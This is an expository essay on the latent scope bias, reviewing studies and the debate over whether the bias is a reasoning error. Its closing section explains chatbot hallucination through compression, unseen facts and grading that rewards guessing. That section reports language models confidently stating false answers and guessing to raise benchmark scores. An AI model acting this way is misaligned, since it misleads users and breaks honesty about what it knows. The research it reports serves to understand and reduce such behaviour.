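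These were small groups. After Stephan questioned how robust the bias is, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The latent scope bias*, ran two larger studies with typed answers and diseases instead of spells. About a third of the answers in each study were noncommittal, such as "both" or "we can't be sure", so more people gave the correct answer than in the original experiment. But the other answers strongly favored the narrow explanation. Among 92 people asked for the "most satisfying" explanation, 55% of answers named the narrow one and 8% the broad one. Among 95 people asked for the "most likely" explanation, 62% named the narrow one and 6% the broad one.

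### Blood tests and shaved heads

Khemlani and colleagues then replaced the visible symptoms with chemicals that only a blood test can detect. Participants played a doctor whose lab was backed up, so some results had not arrived. In a typical problem, the doctor had the result for a chemical that both diseases affect, but not for one that only the broad disease affects.

This time the two diseases could differ in how common they were. The ratio of the narrow disease's base rate to the broad one's was 1:2, 2:3, 1:1, 3:2 or 2:1. Because these ratios are symmetric around 1:1, people with no bias should have given the two diseases the same average rating. Participants instead rated the narrow disease 0.45 points higher on average.

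The ratings should also have changed with the base rates, but Khemlani and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. They were right to draw no strong conclusion, since each ratio appeared in only about 20 of the problems that tested the bias, and the answers were noisy. In the control problems, people gave the narrow disease an average of 0.13, slightly on the "likely" side, even though it couldn't account for the test results. The corresponding average for the spells was −1.33. Khemlani and colleagues suspect that people found the blood tests less engaging than Harry Potter.

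In all these problems, the experimenters listed every effect of every cause, but in everyday life people have to fill in the effects from what they know. The last experiment therefore used odd events and explanations that other participants had made up. For example, George dyed his hair black and then shaved his head. The narrow explanations were that he disliked the new color or had discovered lice, and the broad ones were that he was having a mid-life crisis or going through a fraternity initiation. A separate group had rated how wide a range of events each explanation might cause on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 2.28 for narrow explanations and 3.48 for broad ones.

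People found a narrow explanation most satisfying 64% of the time. The preference was reliable for six of the ten events and reversed for one. This experiment is the weakest because its explanations differed in more than latent scope. For example, lice, the narrow explanation for George shaving his head, has a higher likelihood than a mid-life crisis, because most men having a mid-life crisis keep their hair. People may also have been reluctant to choose the broad explanations because many were unflattering, such as "Jennifer is stupid" or "Daniel is on acid". Khemlani and colleagues acknowledge that the events and explanations may have differed in probability, and rely on the stricter experiments to support their claim.

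### A tribesman with a spear

Sussman and colleagues asked whether people show the same bias when they decide what kind of person or animal they are looking at. A category can have latent scope too, because belonging to it implies features that nobody has checked for.

In their Tokolo problem, half the tribe are hunters and half are spear fishermen. So if we see a man with a spear but don't know whether he has a fisherman's net, he is equally likely to be either.

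Someone who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the man is a hunter should think there is only a one-third chance that he has a net, even though half the tribe carry nets.

The 45 people in the analysis each solved four problems like this, and had to choose one of the two categories. They chose the narrow category 66.7% of the time. In the control problems, where the known feature showed which category was correct (the man has a net, for instance), they chose it only 10.6% of the time. Another problem with the same structure was about a school band in which trumpet players have a star on the front of their shirts, while trombone players have the star and a moon on the back.

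The wording of these problems allows two other readings. People may assume that hunters never carry nets, in which case both groups have two defining features and neither is narrower. They may also take the mention of the spear alone as a hint, since a questioner with a fisherman in mind could have mentioned the net.

A second study avoided both problems by using pictures. Thirty-two people learned to recognize two species of monster by looking at ten examples of each. All Bogwomblers had one body part in common, such as the same arms. All Queezlekins had those arms and also shared a second part, such as the same legs. Two of the ten Bogwomblers had the Queezlekins' legs, so people could see that a Bogwombler might have them too. The participants then saw new monsters standing behind ruined walls and had to feed each one the right food for its species.

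People offered Bogwombler food 68.8% of the time when a wall hid the legs, and 75.0% of the time when they could see that the legs were not a Queezlekin's. So hiding the legs had nearly the same effect as showing that they were the wrong legs. But people were only moderately good at the task, which makes the similarity less striking. They offered Bogwombler food 26.6% of the time even when they could see Queezlekin legs.

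The 2024 paper by Khemlani and colleagues lists studies that found the preference in other kinds of judgment, including how likely a generalization is to be true and what another person intends to do. But in one study about products, people favored the narrow option only when they judged which product had caused something, not when they chose which one to buy.

### A light that children can't see

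Young children show the preference too. In *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children*, Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (2015) adapted the toy that Bonawitz and Lombrozo had used to study simplicity. One color of coin turned on the toy's fan, and another turned on both the fan and a light.

The children, aged four and five, first practiced predicting what each coin would do. In some of these rounds, the experimenter covered the fan or the light and presented this as part of a guessing game. The practice was meant to teach children that covered parts still worked, and to keep them from treating the cover as a hint. Children who repeatedly failed a practice question did not go on to the test.

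For the test, the experimenter covered the light and showed the child a clear bag holding five coins of each color. Both closed their eyes while the experimenter drew a coin and put it in the toy. The fan came on. Since either coin would have turned on the fan, the child had no basis for choosing between them, but 24 of 31 children (77%) said the experimenter had drawn the coin that turned on only the fan.

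Another 32 children saw a bag with eight of the two-effect coins and two of the fan-only coins, which made the broad explanation four times as probable as the narrow one. Eleven children (34%) still chose the narrow explanation, and 21 chose the broad one. The difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance. It is less certain that children in this second group preferred the broad explanation, because a 21 to 11 split could easily occur among children with no preference. In the abstract of *Little Bayesians or little Einsteins?*, which reports the team's full set of studies, Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (2017) said only that strong odds can "attenuate" the bias.

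When the coins were equally common, children chose the narrow explanation by about 3.4 to 1. If they gave it the same head start when the odds were 4 to 1 against it, about 46% should have chosen it. Only 34% did, but in so small a group the difference could be due to chance. Children may therefore give narrow explanations roughly the same head start that Lombrozo's students gave single causes, which was about fourfold. Both estimates assume that people choose explanations in proportion to how probable they seem.

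Another of the team's experiments tested observed and unchecked effects together. Children aged five to eight heard stories such as one about a pig that had eaten a magic acorn. One kind of acorn gives pigs striped ears, a second gives them striped ears and whiskers, and a third does both and also uncurls their tails. The children saw the pig get stripes and whiskers, but a tree hid its tail.

The stripes-only acorn can't explain the whiskers, so a child should rule it out. The other two fit everything the child could see. Johnson reports that, over four such stories, 54 children chose the explanation that matched exactly what they had seen about 65% of the time, the one that left an observed effect unexplained 21% of the time, and the one that predicted an unchecked effect 14% of the time. The last two figures do not differ reliably. Children therefore avoided the explanation that predicted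 an unchecked effect, which might well have been right, about as much as the one that failed to account for what they had seen.

The experimenter asked only what had given the pig its stripes, which may have made the stripes-only acorn more tempting. The experimenter also didn't say how common each acorn was. But the coin experiment, which did set the base rates, found the same aversion to unchecked effects.

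### Predicting as if the narrow explanation were certain

A slight preference for one explanation can do more harm if people then ignore the other. In eight studies reported in *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) found that people often ignored a less plausible hypothesis when making predictions, even after saying it had some chance of being true.

Johnson's thesis describes in detail one of these studies, which used latent scope. Juga snails cause lakes to lose sculpin fish, and scuta snails cause lakes to lose both sculpin fish and crayfish. Crescent Lake has lost its sculpin fish, but it is unknown whether it has lost its crayfish. People chose the more satisfying explanation and then estimated the chance that the lake also had a proliferation of bacteria. In the story, each kind of snail came with bacteria either "occasionally" or "usually".

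If one of the two snails must be responsible, the right prediction is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{bacteria}) = P(\text{juga}) \times P(\text{bacteria} \mid \text{juga}) + P(\text{scuta}) \times P(\text{bacteria} \mid \text{scuta})$$

The figures for both snails should therefore affect the answer. If someone thinks juga snails are 60% likely and scuta snails 40% likely, a change in the scuta figure should move their answer two thirds as much as the same change in the juga figure. Someone who treats juga snails as certain will ignore the scuta figure.

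Of the 109 people who passed the reading checks, 50 chose the narrow explanation in all three of the problems they saw. About 14 would have done so if everyone had guessed. The table shows the average predictions of those 50 people.

| Bacteria with juga snails (narrow) | Bacteria with scuta snails (broad) | Predicted chance of bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | Occasionally | 53.4% |
| Usually | Occasionally | 60.4% |
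| Occasionally | Usually | 53.0% |

Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for juga snails raised the prediction by seven points, but the same change for scuta snails made no difference. If these participants had thought the two explanations equally probable, as they should have, both changes would have had the same effect.

On its own, this study is only modest evidence that people treated the narrow explanation as certain. At odds of 60:40, the change for scuta snails should have raised the prediction by four to five points, and an effect nearly that large would be hard to rule out with 50 people. When Johnson included everyone who had passed the checks, none of the three averages differed significantly. Johnson suggests that the people who had sometimes chosen the broad explanation added too much noise.

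The same thing happened when the explanations differed in other ways, which strengthens the case. In one experiment in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), one explanation named one kind of snail and the other named two. People who thought the simpler explanation was at least as probable as the complex one still gave the complex one a 34% chance on average. Yet their predictions about the bacteria were nearly the same whether or not the complex explanation made bacteria more likely (59% and 60%). In a later experiment, people could combine the possibilities when the problem stated all the probabilities they needed.

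## Is the latent scope bias an error or a sensible reading of the question?

Psychologists disagree about why people judge the narrow explanation more probable when the unchecked effect could just as well be present. One group argues that people mistakenly guess from how common the effect usually is. Stephan argues that many people take the missing information as a hint, which can be good reasoning. He also argues that most of the others give the right answer when the study lets them.

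### Guessing at the missing evidence

In *Sense-making under ignorance* (2016), Johnson, Greeshma Rajeev-Kumar and Frank Keil proposed that people rely on "inferred evidence", meaning they guess what missing evidence would show and then reason as if they had observed it. In Johnson's example, a murder in a manor house has two equally likely suspects. If Professor Plum did it, the candlestick will be dented. If Colonel Mustard did it, the candlestick will be dented and the carpet will be muddy. The candlestick is dented, but someone cleaned the floor before the detectives thought to check for mud.

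Suppose the family dog muddies the carpet on 10% of days. Someone using inferred evidence relies on that rate to estimate a 10% chance that there was mud on the day of the murder. Mud would suggest that Mustard is guilty and a clean carpet that Plum is, so this person gives Plum a 90% chance of being guilty, although the right answer is 50%.

The mistake is to apply a figure for all days to the day of a murder. In 200 such murders, 100 by each man, Mustard would leave mud all 100 times, and the dog would muddy the carpet on 10 of the days when Plum is guilty. The chance of mud is then 110 in 200, or 55%. Since nobody checked the carpet, the detectives can't rule out any of the 200 cases, which leaves 100 for each suspect. Johnson suggests that people use the all-days figure because it takes effort to imagine only the days on which one of these two men has killed someone.

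If people reason this way, their preference for the narrow explanation should weaken, and might reverse, as the unchecked effect becomes more common. In the first experiment, 33 people solved problems such as diagnosing a robot. One fault always turns on a signal, and an equally common fault always turns on that signal and a second one. The first signal is on, but nobody knows whether the second is. The experimenters varied how many robots in a survey had the second signal on. Ratings ran from −5 (the narrow explanation) to 5 (the broad one).

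| Robots with the second signal on | Chance of the narrow fault, if the second signal would prove the broad one | Chance of the narrow fault, allowing for other causes of the signal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95% | −1.95 |
| 35% | 65% | 74% | −1.25 |
| 65% | 35% | 61% | 0.86 |
| 95% | 5% | 51% | 2.80 |

The correct chance of the broad fault is 50% in every row, so the ratings should all have been 0. The two middle columns show what people would conclude if they used the survey figure as the chance that this robot's second signal is on. In the first, they also assume that the signal would prove the broad fault. In the second, they recognize that if both faults are rare and the signal is common, something else must usually turn it on, so the signal will often be on in a robot with the narrow fault too. People who recognized this would never favor the broad fault.

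Participants did favor it at 65% and 95%, so they seem to have made two mistakes: guessing that the second signal was on because it usually is, and then counting it as evidence for the broad fault. In the manor example, this would be like blaming Mustard because the dog muddies the carpet almost every day.

Each person saw all four percentages, so the purpose of the experiment was easy to guess. To see whether people would respond to any number, the experimenters gave another 34 people the same percentages for the signal already known to be on. Their average ratings stayed between −0.50 and −1.18, so a tendency to respond to any number explains little of the effect.

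In a second experiment, each of 293 people saw only one percentage. They played a doctor waiting for a lab test result. The average rating was −0.64 when 25% of people had the unchecked abnormality, −0.13 when 50% did and 0.20 when 75% did. The percentage clearly affected the answers, but if the three groups were about equal in size, only the average at 25% differs reliably from 0. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the preference reverses. Johnson took the slightly negative average at 50% as a sign that something besides inferred evidence affected the answers, but it could easily be chance.

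Johnson and his colleagues also looked for signs that people were making this guess. They asked 158 people to rank the base rates of the two causes and the two effects by how useful each would be for a diagnosis. People most often ranked the base rate of the unchecked effect first (32% of rankings), although only the base rates of the causes matter.

In another experiment, people had to say which of two equally common species a deer belonged to. Both species have white spots, but only one has semi-hollow antlers. People could see the spots but didn't know whether the deer had semi-hollow antlers. When no other species had such antlers, they leaned toward the narrow species, which lacks them (−0.56). When most other species had them, they showed no preference (0.03). A separate group put the chance that the deer had semi-hollow antlers at 36% in the first case and 63% in the second. Both figures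 should have been 50%, because the deer could not belong to any of the other species.

In the 2011 spell experiments, by contrast, people put the chance of the unchecked symptom almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because the story gave them no information about how common the symptoms were. But then inferred evidence can't easily explain why other people who read about the same spells preferred the narrow one.

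The deer and robot examples are invented, but people responded in much the same way to a story based on the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. In the story, the gunman's motive was either a personal feud or terrorism, and it was too early to know whether a terrorist organization would claim responsibility. People leaned toward the feud when they read that such claims are rare (−0.37) and had no preference when they read that such claims are common (0.02).

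*How does the latent scope bias occur?*, a 2022 conference paper by Yuki Tsukamura and three colleagues, tested the inferred evidence account by modeling people's judgments mathematically. A model in which people use Bayesian reasoning but underestimate the probability of the unchecked effect fit the judgments better than one based on psychological utility. The paper treats this as support for the account, and also reports that people differed considerably in how biased they were. However, people who took missing information as a hint would also be using Bayesian reasoning, so the better fit doesn't show why their estimates were low. This line of work also calls for caution because the journal *Cognitive Studies* now lists an article on the same modeling by Tsukamura, Wakai and colleagues (2022) under the heading *Retraction*.

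### When not knowing is a clue

Stephan doubts that inferred evidence explains the Tokolo problem, in which a traveler sees a tribesman with a spear and doesn't know whether he also has a fisherman's net. The story mentions only that half the tribe are fishermen, who carry nets. Readers seem unlikely to ignore this and think about how rare nets are in the world.

Readers may reason that a traveler close enough to see a spear would probably see a net too. Stephan calls the ease of telling whether a feature is present its diagnosability. If a net would have been easy to see, not knowing whether the man has one suggests that he doesn't and that he is a hunter.

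Bayes' rule shows when this reasoning works. Hunters and fishermen are equally common and both carry spears, so only the traveler's ignorance can shift the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{hunter} \mid \text{unsure about the net})}{P(\text{fisherman} \mid \text{unsure about the net})} = \frac{P(\text{unsure} \mid \text{no net})}{P(\text{unsure} \mid \text{net})}$$

Suppose the traveler meets 100 hunters, who have no nets, and 100 fishermen, who do.

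| How often the traveler notices a net that is there | How often the traveler confirms that there is no net | Hunters the traveler is unsure about | Fishermen the traveler is unsure about | Chance that an unsure case is a hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 10 | 70 | 13% |

Not knowing whether the man has a net is evidence that he is a hunter only if the traveler would notice a net when there is one more often than confirm its absence when there isn't. In the second row, nets are easy to see but so is their absence, so the odds stay even. The first row fits a net that is usually in plain view but might be folded up somewhere, so the traveler can rarely be sure that a man has none. One of Stephan's participants reasoned this way, writing that the net could be in the man's clothing or on the ground,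 but that he was more likely a hunter because he seemed to have no net.

The story includes none of these percentages, so readers have to imagine the scene. They are right to prefer the hunter if they picture the first row, but not if they picture the second.

Diagnosability may also explain part of a result that Johnson attributes to inferred evidence. People sorted everyday things into two types without knowing about one feature, and they leaned toward the narrow type by 0.63 points when that feature was rare and by 0.25 points when it was common. For a clock, the rare feature was being red and the common one was needing batteries. Anyone who can see that a clock is rectangular can also see whether it is red, but not whether it needs batteries. Not every pair has this flaw, since it is no harder to see that a coat has full sleeves than that it is made of silk.

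### When people can answer "50:50"

Stephan tested these ideas in six experiments with 2,200 people in total. The first three varied diagnosability. In one version of the Tokolo story, hunters and fishermen both wear feathered headdresses, and fishermen also have a golden molar. A traveler could easily see a headdress without seeing a back tooth, so not knowing about the tooth is little evidence that it is absent.

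The first experiment used forced choice, like the original study, and diagnosability made no difference. In the version with the spear and net, 80% of people chose the hunter, as did 93% in the version with the headdress and tooth. People then wrote what they would have answered if they could have written anything. About a third in each version wrote that the two were equally likely. Another third of those who read about the net wrote that it was probably absent because it would have been visible, compared with 5% of those who read about the tooth. Some of the others gave a different reason, such as that a traveler on land is more likely to meet a hunter.

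The second experiment used the same two stories, but people answered on the scale with the 50:50 midpoint. The table compares its results with those of the first experiment and a later one, about gene mutations, that varied the wording of the question.

| Story | Type of answer | People | Narrow explanation | Equally likely or satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear and net | Forced choice | 40 | 80% | not allowed |
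| Headdress and tooth | Forced choice | 40 | 93% | not allowed |
| Spear and net | Scale | 50 | 24% | 74% |
| Headdress and tooth | Scale | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| Mutations, "is the most probable" | Scale | 240 | 11% | 83% |
| Mutations, "is the most satisfying" | Scale | 240 | 22% | 69% |
| Mutations, "would be the most satisfying" | Scale | 240 | 28% | 67% |

For the tooth, all 50 people who were allowed to say that the odds were even did so, but when 40 others had to choose, 37 named the hunter.

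Diagnosability doesn't explain why almost everyone broke the tie the same way, because a missing tooth isn't a clue. Stephan suggests that people who have to choose look for any reason to justify it. But reasons made up on the spot should sometimes favor the fisherman, and only six of the 40 gave a reason unrelated to visibility, such as where one meets hunters.

Diagnosability did matter when people answered on the scale. A quarter of the people who read about the net favored the hunter, and over half of these wrote that a net would have been visible. A third experiment, with 252 people, used a desert plant, a stamp and a watch. The average rating was −0.48 when the unknown feature, such as the plant's thick green leaves, was as easy to see as the known one, and 0.06 when the unknown feature, such as venom in the stem, was hidden. The watch was an exception, because nearly everyone who read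 about it answered 50:50.

The next two experiments tested whether "satisfying" means something different from "probable". A patient had one of two equally common mutations. The narrow mutation causes abnormal levels of one blood substance, and the broad mutation causes abnormal levels of that substance and a second. When the abnormalities shortened life, 26% of people called the narrow mutation more satisfying, but only 10% called it more probable. When the effects were healthy and lengthened life, 24% called the broad mutation more satisfying and 12% called it more probable. Some people were evidently choosing the better news for the patient, and one in five of those asked about satisfaction said so.

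The larger of the two experiments, with 720 people, used only the harmful version. As the table shows, the word "satisfying" doubled the share who preferred the narrow mutation, even with the "is" wording used in earlier studies. But only 5% of the people who read the "is" wording said they were thinking of the patient's interests, so this misreading may explain only part of the increase.

In the last experiment, 560 people saw a picture of a duck with either a blue beak and its feet under water, or blue feet and its head under water. Two mutations were equally common. One caused only the visible change, and the other caused both changes. An automatic camera had taken the picture, so participants couldn't treat someone's failure to mention the hidden body part as a hint. Half of them also learned that only 5% of the lake's ducks had the change they couldn't check for.

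The average rating was −0.04 without this figure and −0.275 with it, and the share of people who favored the narrow mutation was 6% without it and 12% with it. Some wrote that the duck's feet were probably not blue because blue feet are rare, which is the error that Johnson and his colleagues describe. Stephan accepts that this error is real but concludes that few people make it. When the same participants saw a duck with both changes, 87% correctly chose the single mutation that causes both over combinations of mutations.

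The 5% figure had a much larger effect in Johnson's robot experiment, where the average rating was −1.95. If each point on the scale is worth ten percentage points, that rating corresponds to about 70% for the narrow explanation, compared with about 53% for Stephan's −0.275. Johnson's participants saw four different percentages and answered a question about satisfaction. Both differences may have inflated the effect. Stephan's participants in the mutation and duck experiments had to pass a comprehension test within three attempts, and their scale had the right answer printed in the middle. His results show how attentive people respond with these aids, and people may do worse without them.

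### Lost results and coffee stains

Before Stephan's experiments, Johnson and his colleagues tested whether people treat missing information as a hint. In a study of 290 people, participants slightly favored the narrow explanation both when the result of a second test had not come back from the lab (−0.18) and when the story gave no reason for the missing result (−0.20). Since the reason made no difference, Johnson and his colleagues concluded that such hints matter little. When the story didn't mention the second test at all, participants favored the narrow explanation by 0.85 points.

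Stephan replies that a late result can itself be a hint. If one result is back and the other isn't, the lab may have done a quick test that found only the first abnormality and then ordered more tests. Stephan therefore ran another experiment in which the result was unknown because the doctor had spilled coffee on that part of the letter, a reason that couldn't depend on the result. This cut the share of people favoring the narrow disease from 29% to 12%, and the average rating of −0.167 did not differ significantly from 0.

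That average is almost the same as Johnson's −0.18, which was significant in a larger sample. The coffee-stain result is also compatible with a lead of nearly half a point, as large as the one for the spear and net. In both studies, the bias was small when people had a reason for the missing result, but Johnson interprets this as the bias persisting, while Stephan interprets it as the bias nearly disappearing.

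One of Johnson's other experiments is harder for Stephan to explain. It gave 82 people various reasons why a result was unknown. The narrow explanation led by 0.3 to 0.6 points when the lab had misplaced the result, the technician's handwriting was illegible or the equipment had failed. It led by about 0.9 when no test for the substance existed or the substance was too small for any test to detect. The bias was strongest when the missing result gave no hint about whether the substance was abnormal, since the result is unknown either way if no test can detect the substance.

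Johnson suggests that people find it harder to imagine an effect that nobody could observe, so they guess that it is absent. But participants were asked for the most satisfying explanation, and people could find an untestable explanation unsatisfying without thinking it improbable. Asking which explanation is more probable would help separate these possibilities.

### Forty-four studies

In 2024, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues, the psychologists who had reported the bias, replied with a list of 44 studies: 35 earlier ones, seven by Stephan and two new ones of their own. Most found a preference for the narrow explanation, across many subjects, wordings and types of answer. The psychologists concluded that the bias is robust and replicable.

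Participants in the two new studies typed their answers, so forced choice can't explain why 55% and 62% of the answers were narrow. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain it either, since the 62% came from the study that asked for the "most likely" explanation. Khemlani and colleagues report that 127 of the 187 people showed the bias, whereas only a minority did in Stephan's scale experiments.

But these studies don't answer the objection about diagnosability. The stories didn't explain why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so readers could assume that someone would have noticed those symptoms if they had been present. To answer the objection, Khemlani and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which the missing evidence was explained or hidden. Of those, the 2011 blood-test experiment had only 25 participants, and the monster experiment didn't let participants indicate a tie.

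About a third of typed answers were noncommittal, even though asking for "the most likely" explanation implies that there is one. That puts typed answers between forced choice, where nobody can answer that the explanations are tied, and Stephan's labeled scale, where 67% to 100% of people correctly did so in the experiments in the table. This comparison is rough because the stories differed, but it suggests that many people recognize a tie when reminded that it is a possible answer.

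Khemlani and colleagues defend forced choice as realistic because people outside the laboratory often have to commit to one option, as when a doctor has to start one treatment or the other. If the odds are even, neither choice is a mistake, and 100 doctors who all treat the narrow disease will be right about as often as if they had tossed coins. But all the patients they get wrong will have the broad disease. A shared way of breaking ties can therefore do harm even if no doctor holds a false belief. It does more harm if doctors forget that they were guessing, as people seemed to do in the lake experiment.

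The number of studies is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Johnson's average of −0.18 on an eleven-point scale and the 80% who chose the hunter both count as a narrow preference. With enough participants, even a tiny bias is statistically significant, so many studies could find an effect that rarely matters. Estimating its size would require combining the results on a common scale, giving larger studies more weight and separating the types of answer.

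The list also includes six entries, out of 44, that don't report a narrow preference. One found no preference when it asked about unchecked symptoms, another found no significant difference, and a third found that children preferred the broad explanation when it was four times as probable. The other three measured something else, such as which base rates people consider relevant. At least nine more entries found the preference only under some conditions, for instance when the unchecked effect was rare. One or more of the reply's four authors worked on 36 of the 44 studies, and seven of the other eight are Stephan's.

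Khemlani and colleagues cite the duck experiment as a case where the bias persisted even with all of Stephan's precautions in place at once. But it persisted only among participants who learned that the hidden feature was rare. For the others, the average was almost exactly 0. The experiment therefore supports inferred evidence as a cause of the bias, but not a general dislike of unchecked effects.

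Khemlani and colleagues have a stronger argument about people's written reasons. Stephan's case against inferred evidence relies partly on the fact that only 11 of the 720 people in the larger mutation experiment mentioned rarity. Khemlani and colleagues reply that inferred evidence was meant to describe assumptions people can't put into words. If so, changing the stated rarity and seeing whether answers change is a better test than asking people for their reasons. Both sides have such evidence. Stating that the hidden feature was rare doubled the share of narrow answers about the ducks, and replacing the net with a tooth eliminated those answers.

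### What both sides accept

Both sides now accept that the correct answer in these problems is 50:50, and that average judgments that depart from it usually favor the narrow explanation. They also agree that people differ a great deal and that learning that an effect is rare misleads some of them. Stephan even accepts the general idea behind inferred evidence, that people try to guess whether the unchecked effect is present. The two sides disagree about how often that guess comes from irrelevant base rates and how often it comes from a sensible reading of the story.

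Stephan also uses "robust" differently from Khemlani and colleagues. For Stephan, a robust bias is one that most people show and that changes only slightly with the wording and the type of answer, and the latent scope bias does not meet that standard. Khemlani and colleagues consider it robust because it keeps appearing across different tasks. They point out that a small bias can matter if it is common, as can a rare one if it is large.

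Neither account easily explains why most young children chose the coin that turned on only the fan. Half of the coins turned on the light, so it was not rare. The experimenter had also covered the light, so not seeing it gave no hint that it was off. However, the children had to choose one of the two coins.

Stephan suggests that the bias may weaken as children grow up, but that adults may still be drawn to the narrow explanation at first. Two people in the duck experiment wrote that they were inclined to choose the narrow mutation until they remembered that part of the duck was under water. If other adults correct themselves in the same way, the bias should be stronger when they have to answer quickly.

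## Do several causes explain a chatbot's false statements better than one analogy?

In the experiments on aliens, spells and robots, the experimenters invented the causes, so they knew the right answer. Explanations of real AI systems can't be checked against an answer known in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, and they sometimes make fluent, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. A well-known explanation compares the model to a compressed image file. This is a one-mechanism analogy, which explains a system's behavior by the way one familiar thing works. Researchers have also identified several contributing causes, and an explanation that includes them is a multi-factor account. The evidence can show which of the two is more accurate, regardless of which one people prefer.

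### A photocopier that changed the numbers

In his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Ted Chiang (2023) described a photocopier that altered a floor plan. The plan labeled three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy labeled all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier stored similar-looking parts of an image only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same.

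Chiang suggested that a language model is a lossy copy of the text on the Web, meaning a compressed copy that discards detail. If the copy keeps only 1% of the original, the model has to fill the gaps with plausible text. The results are like the copier's room labels, which were easy to read, so nobody could spot the mistake without checking the original.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculated the minimum error rate that limited memory causes. Storing a fact with ten equally likely answers takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so 160 bits can hold about 48 such facts. A model that has to fit 500 of them into 160 bits will get at least 65% wrong on average, however it stores them.

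Wang and colleagues then taught made-up facts to real language models. They trained only a small add-on to each model, which let them vary the room available for new facts. As the number of facts grew, the models made more mistakes about facts they had already been taught, and the error rate approached the 90% expected from guessing among ten answers. A larger add-on delayed the decline in accuracy. Compression is therefore a cause of false answers, at least for made-up facts without any pattern, but the researchers say it is not a complete theory of hallucination.

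*Do You Remember?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that all hallucination by generative AI comes from lossy compression. On this view, training a model to avoid falsehoods can reduce them but not remove their cause.

### Facts the training text can't teach

Some facts never appear in a model's training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyzed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They assumed that this text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling from the text because the patterns recur, but it can't infer a person's birthday from patterns if the text never gives it.

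To estimate how much is missing, they used an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of examples that concern something mentioned only once is roughly the chance that the next example will concern something new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for these people anyway, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

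The theorem behind this estimate has some correction terms. For birthdays, it guarantees with 99% probability that

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *N* is the number of training examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates per person. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. If, for illustration, *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate is at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

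This result applies only to models that have had no further training. Later training can teach a model to abstain by saying "I don't know" or something similar. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Grades that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this system, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model gets the highest average score by always guessing.

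With a penalty for errors, guessing can lower the expected score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later paper by the same group, compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy because accuracy counts only right answers.

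Training experiments show that rewards affect whether a model declines to answer. In *KARL* (2026), models trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward stopped abstaining altogether. A reward that took account of what each model knew reduced the hallucination rate by 38.6% in one model and 20.3% in another, compared with the untrained models, and accuracy rose slightly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

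It is harder to show that commercial models still guess because of benchmark scores. Companies use these scores to choose among models and training methods, but Kalai and colleagues support the causal claim by reasoning about incentives, not by experiment.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models adjust when the question states the penalty for an error. They report that four leading models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Even when the instructions discouraged guessing, the models seem to have been poor at identifying which questions they could answer correctly.

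### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

A model can misjudge what it knows by mistaking familiarity for knowledge. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declines to answer by default, but that a signal for familiar people and topics switches this default off. Claude can therefore say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about the unknown "Michael Batkin".

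When the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" signal, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen without interference if Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) also found internal signals of whether a model recognizes a person or thing. A model can recognize something without having correct information about it. In a small follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, but changing the recognition signal still affected its answers.

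In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know", just before it started its reply. Across ten models, this comparison correctly ranked an answerable question against an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Yet the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%).

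The parts of the models that favor answering tend to act early, while the parts that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Nguyen and colleagues go too far in concluding that hallucination is a failure of control, not of knowledge. A signal that ranks one pair in five wrongly is unreliable, so some of the 27% must come from bad information about what the model knows.

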